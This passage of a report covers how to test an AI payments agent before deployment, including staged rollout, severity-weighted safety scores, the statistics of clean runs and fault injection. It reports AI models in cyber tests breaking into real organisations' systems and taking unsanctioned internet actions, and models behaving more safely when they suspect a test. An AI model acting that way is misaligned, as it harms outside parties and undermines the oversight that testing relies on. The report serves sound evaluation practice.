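The company could next let the agent pay 20 long-standing suppliers, with a cap of $5,000 a day, while the clerk pays everyone else. Only this stage tests all six features together, with real credentials and real money. But the company won't see how the agent handles an invoice above the cap, such as one for $40,000, or how it behaves with more than a few weeks of memory.

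The IMDA suggests limiting the first release by users, tools or systems. GovTech Singapore limited all three when it introduced programming agents in October 2025. Only its own employees could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. GovTech planned to extend access to other agencies and then to contractors. The first phase revealed problems that a sandbox might have missed, such as the burden on people who had to keep approving the agents' requests.

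### How often and how badly

Many measures of agents count errors without accounting for their severity. One in Lassiter and Bent's survey is the share of tool calls that an agent gets entirely right. By that measure, paying $42,000 instead of $4,200 counts the same as looking up an order under the wrong date.

Safety tests have often measured whether models comply with harmful requests. Rabanser and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, as an example, but they wanted to know how much damage an agent does when it fails at a legitimate task, which is the more common worry with a payments agent.

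Their measure separates frequency from severity. *S*<sub>comp</sub> is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no constraint, such as a rule against unauthorised changes. For each of the other tasks, they take the worst breach and give it a weight of 0.25 if it is low in severity, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. *S*<sub>harm</sub> is 1 minus the average of those weights. The safety score is then

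$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}}).$$

The product is the chance of a breach multiplied by its average severity. Suppose the furniture company tests two versions of its agent.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a breach | 4% | 1% |
| Severity of each breach | Low (0.25) | High (1) |
| *S*<sub>comp</sub> | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| *S*<sub>harm</sub> | 0.75 | 0 |
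| Safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two versions have equal scores but may cause different losses. If a low-severity breach costs $50 and a high-severity one costs $2,000, then over 6,000 invoices version A costs the company $12,000 and version B costs it $120,000. The weights treat a high-severity breach as four times as bad as a low-severity one, but in this example it costs 40 times as much. A company should therefore look at the two parts separately and use its own dollar figures where it can.

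Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. However, their combined safety score can also hide such an agent.

In the customer-service tests, recent models committed far fewer breaches than older ones, and most breaches were of low or medium severity. The most common breach for every model was a wrong charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone planning a payments agent. These results come from only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the breaches.

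Skill at a task doesn't seem to predict safety either. *AcademiClaw* (2026) found only a weak correlation between six models' safety scores and their task scores. A Gemini model committed 217 high-severity violations, mostly by opening files outside its assigned folder. Whether that is severe depends on what those files contain, which a general benchmark can't account for.

### What 300 clean runs show

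Suppose the company tests its agent on 300 randomly chosen invoices and finds no wrong payments. If the true error rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, that is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

An agent with a 1% error rate would therefore pass about one time in 20, so a pass rules out error rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the agent would make 60 wrong payments on 6,000 invoices over the next six months, totaling $120,000 at the average invoice value.

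For other numbers of clean runs, the highest rate left open is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Clean runs | Highest error rate left open | Wrong payments in 6,000 invoices at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 180 |
| 300 | 1% | 60 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 12 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 |

The payments agent in the earlier examples gets one payment in 500 wrong and would pass the 300-run test 55% of the time. A much worse agent could pass more often. An agent with a fault that emptied the $5 million account once in every 10,000 payments, or about every ten months, would pass 97% of the time.

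Even these figures assume the 300 runs are independent. If the company tests ten invoices 30 times each, and the agent always treats the same invoice the same way, the company has only ten independent observations. Ten error-free results are consistent with an error rate as high as 26%.

Repeating a task is still useful when behaviour varies. *BARC-Bench* (2026) has agents attempt each of 110 tasks five times and counts a task as safe only if all five attempts are safe. An agent that does something unsafe in one attempt in ten would pass a task 59% of the time under that rule, but almost always if one safe attempt were enough. GPT-6 Astra had the best score under the stricter rule.

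Injecting faults finds rare harms much faster. Suppose the bank's confirmation gets lost in one payment in 2,000, and the agent then pays again half the time. A double payment would happen once in 4,000 payments, and 300 random runs would have a 7% chance of including one. If the company deliberately loses the confirmation every time, ten runs have a 99.9% chance of including a double payment. It can then estimate how often double payments would really happen by checking the bank's records for how often confirmations get lost.

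Random runs are even less informative about attacks, because a thief doesn't choose invoices at random. A thief who finds an invoice that fools the agent can send it again, so a success rate of one in 10,000 in random tests could rise to one in two in real attacks.

Fault injection covers only the faults that someone has thought of. For the most severe harms, the company also needs the worst-case analysis from its inventory of permissions. Aviation and nuclear power have the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Proving that rate through test flights alone would take three billion hours without such an error. They also note that nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail. The furniture company's analysis is simpler because a $200,000 daily cap in the bank's own software limits the day's loss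 whether the agent fails once in 300 payments or once in a million.

### Tests that reached real systems

A test with live connections can do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had given the test environments internet access they should not have had. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

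The earliest of these incidents was in April. Anthropic found them all in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted a review. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything.

The problem involved six of the 141,006 runs in the review, about one in 23,500. If they had been spread evenly, a sample of 300 runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including one. But four of the six came from the same test, so reading a few records of that test might have revealed the problem months earlier. Rare harms often cluster like this, which is another reason to test particular situations as well as random ones.

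The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident the same month, although it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security test. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, which a human maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

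AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, which is a useful real example of a shutdown. But the agents' behaviour had started three days before that alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

Both organisations were testing hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, so their rates don't apply to a payments agent. But the practical lesson for the furniture company is that if it connects a test to the real bank or real email, it needs the caps, monitoring and off switch in place before the first run. The IMDA likewise advises weighing the value of a realistic test against the risk of giving an agent real tools too early.

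### Agents that recognise a test

A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the agent behaves better when it is being tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may do this. In *SayDo*, models acted unsafely in 29% of episodes where their written reasoning showed that they suspected a test, and in 38% of the other episodes.

Each of the three models with enough episodes of both kinds showed the same pattern, although the gap was small for one of them. The suspicion may not have caused the safer behaviour, because some settings may have both looked more like a test and made it easier to act safely.

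The effect on the overall result was small because models showed suspicion in only 14% of episodes. The unsafe rate was 37% across all episodes and 38% in those without suspicion. But a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing. An agent that recognised every test and behaved well each time would pass 300 runs, or 30,000, regardless of what it did in production. The 1% limit therefore applies only if the agent behaves the same way outside the test.

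An agent can also become less careful because it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access, and much of the time they treated the real systems they attacked as part of the exercise.

Shadow running helps because the invoices are real, so the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. If the agent is noticeably more careful in the sandbox than in shadow running, the company should trust the sandbox results less.

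### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent usually can't tell whether the developer has already done this testing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025.

| What they looked for | Number of agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
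| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Published results on the agent's abilities | 9 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index website, only four of the 13 agents with the most advanced autonomy disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent's behaviour.

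Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, and some have probably published more since. Only four of the 30 gave Staufer and colleagues substantive comments on their entries. Still, buyers can't rely on tests they can't see. HubSpot, for example, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its agent platform, but didn't publish the method or results.

Even with better disclosure, the company would need to run its own tests. Staufer and colleagues point out that a platform's developer can't anticipate every setting in which customers will use its agents. No developer will have tested the furniture company's agent with that company's supplier records, bank permissions and clerk. The company also needs to test the stop button, because some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once.
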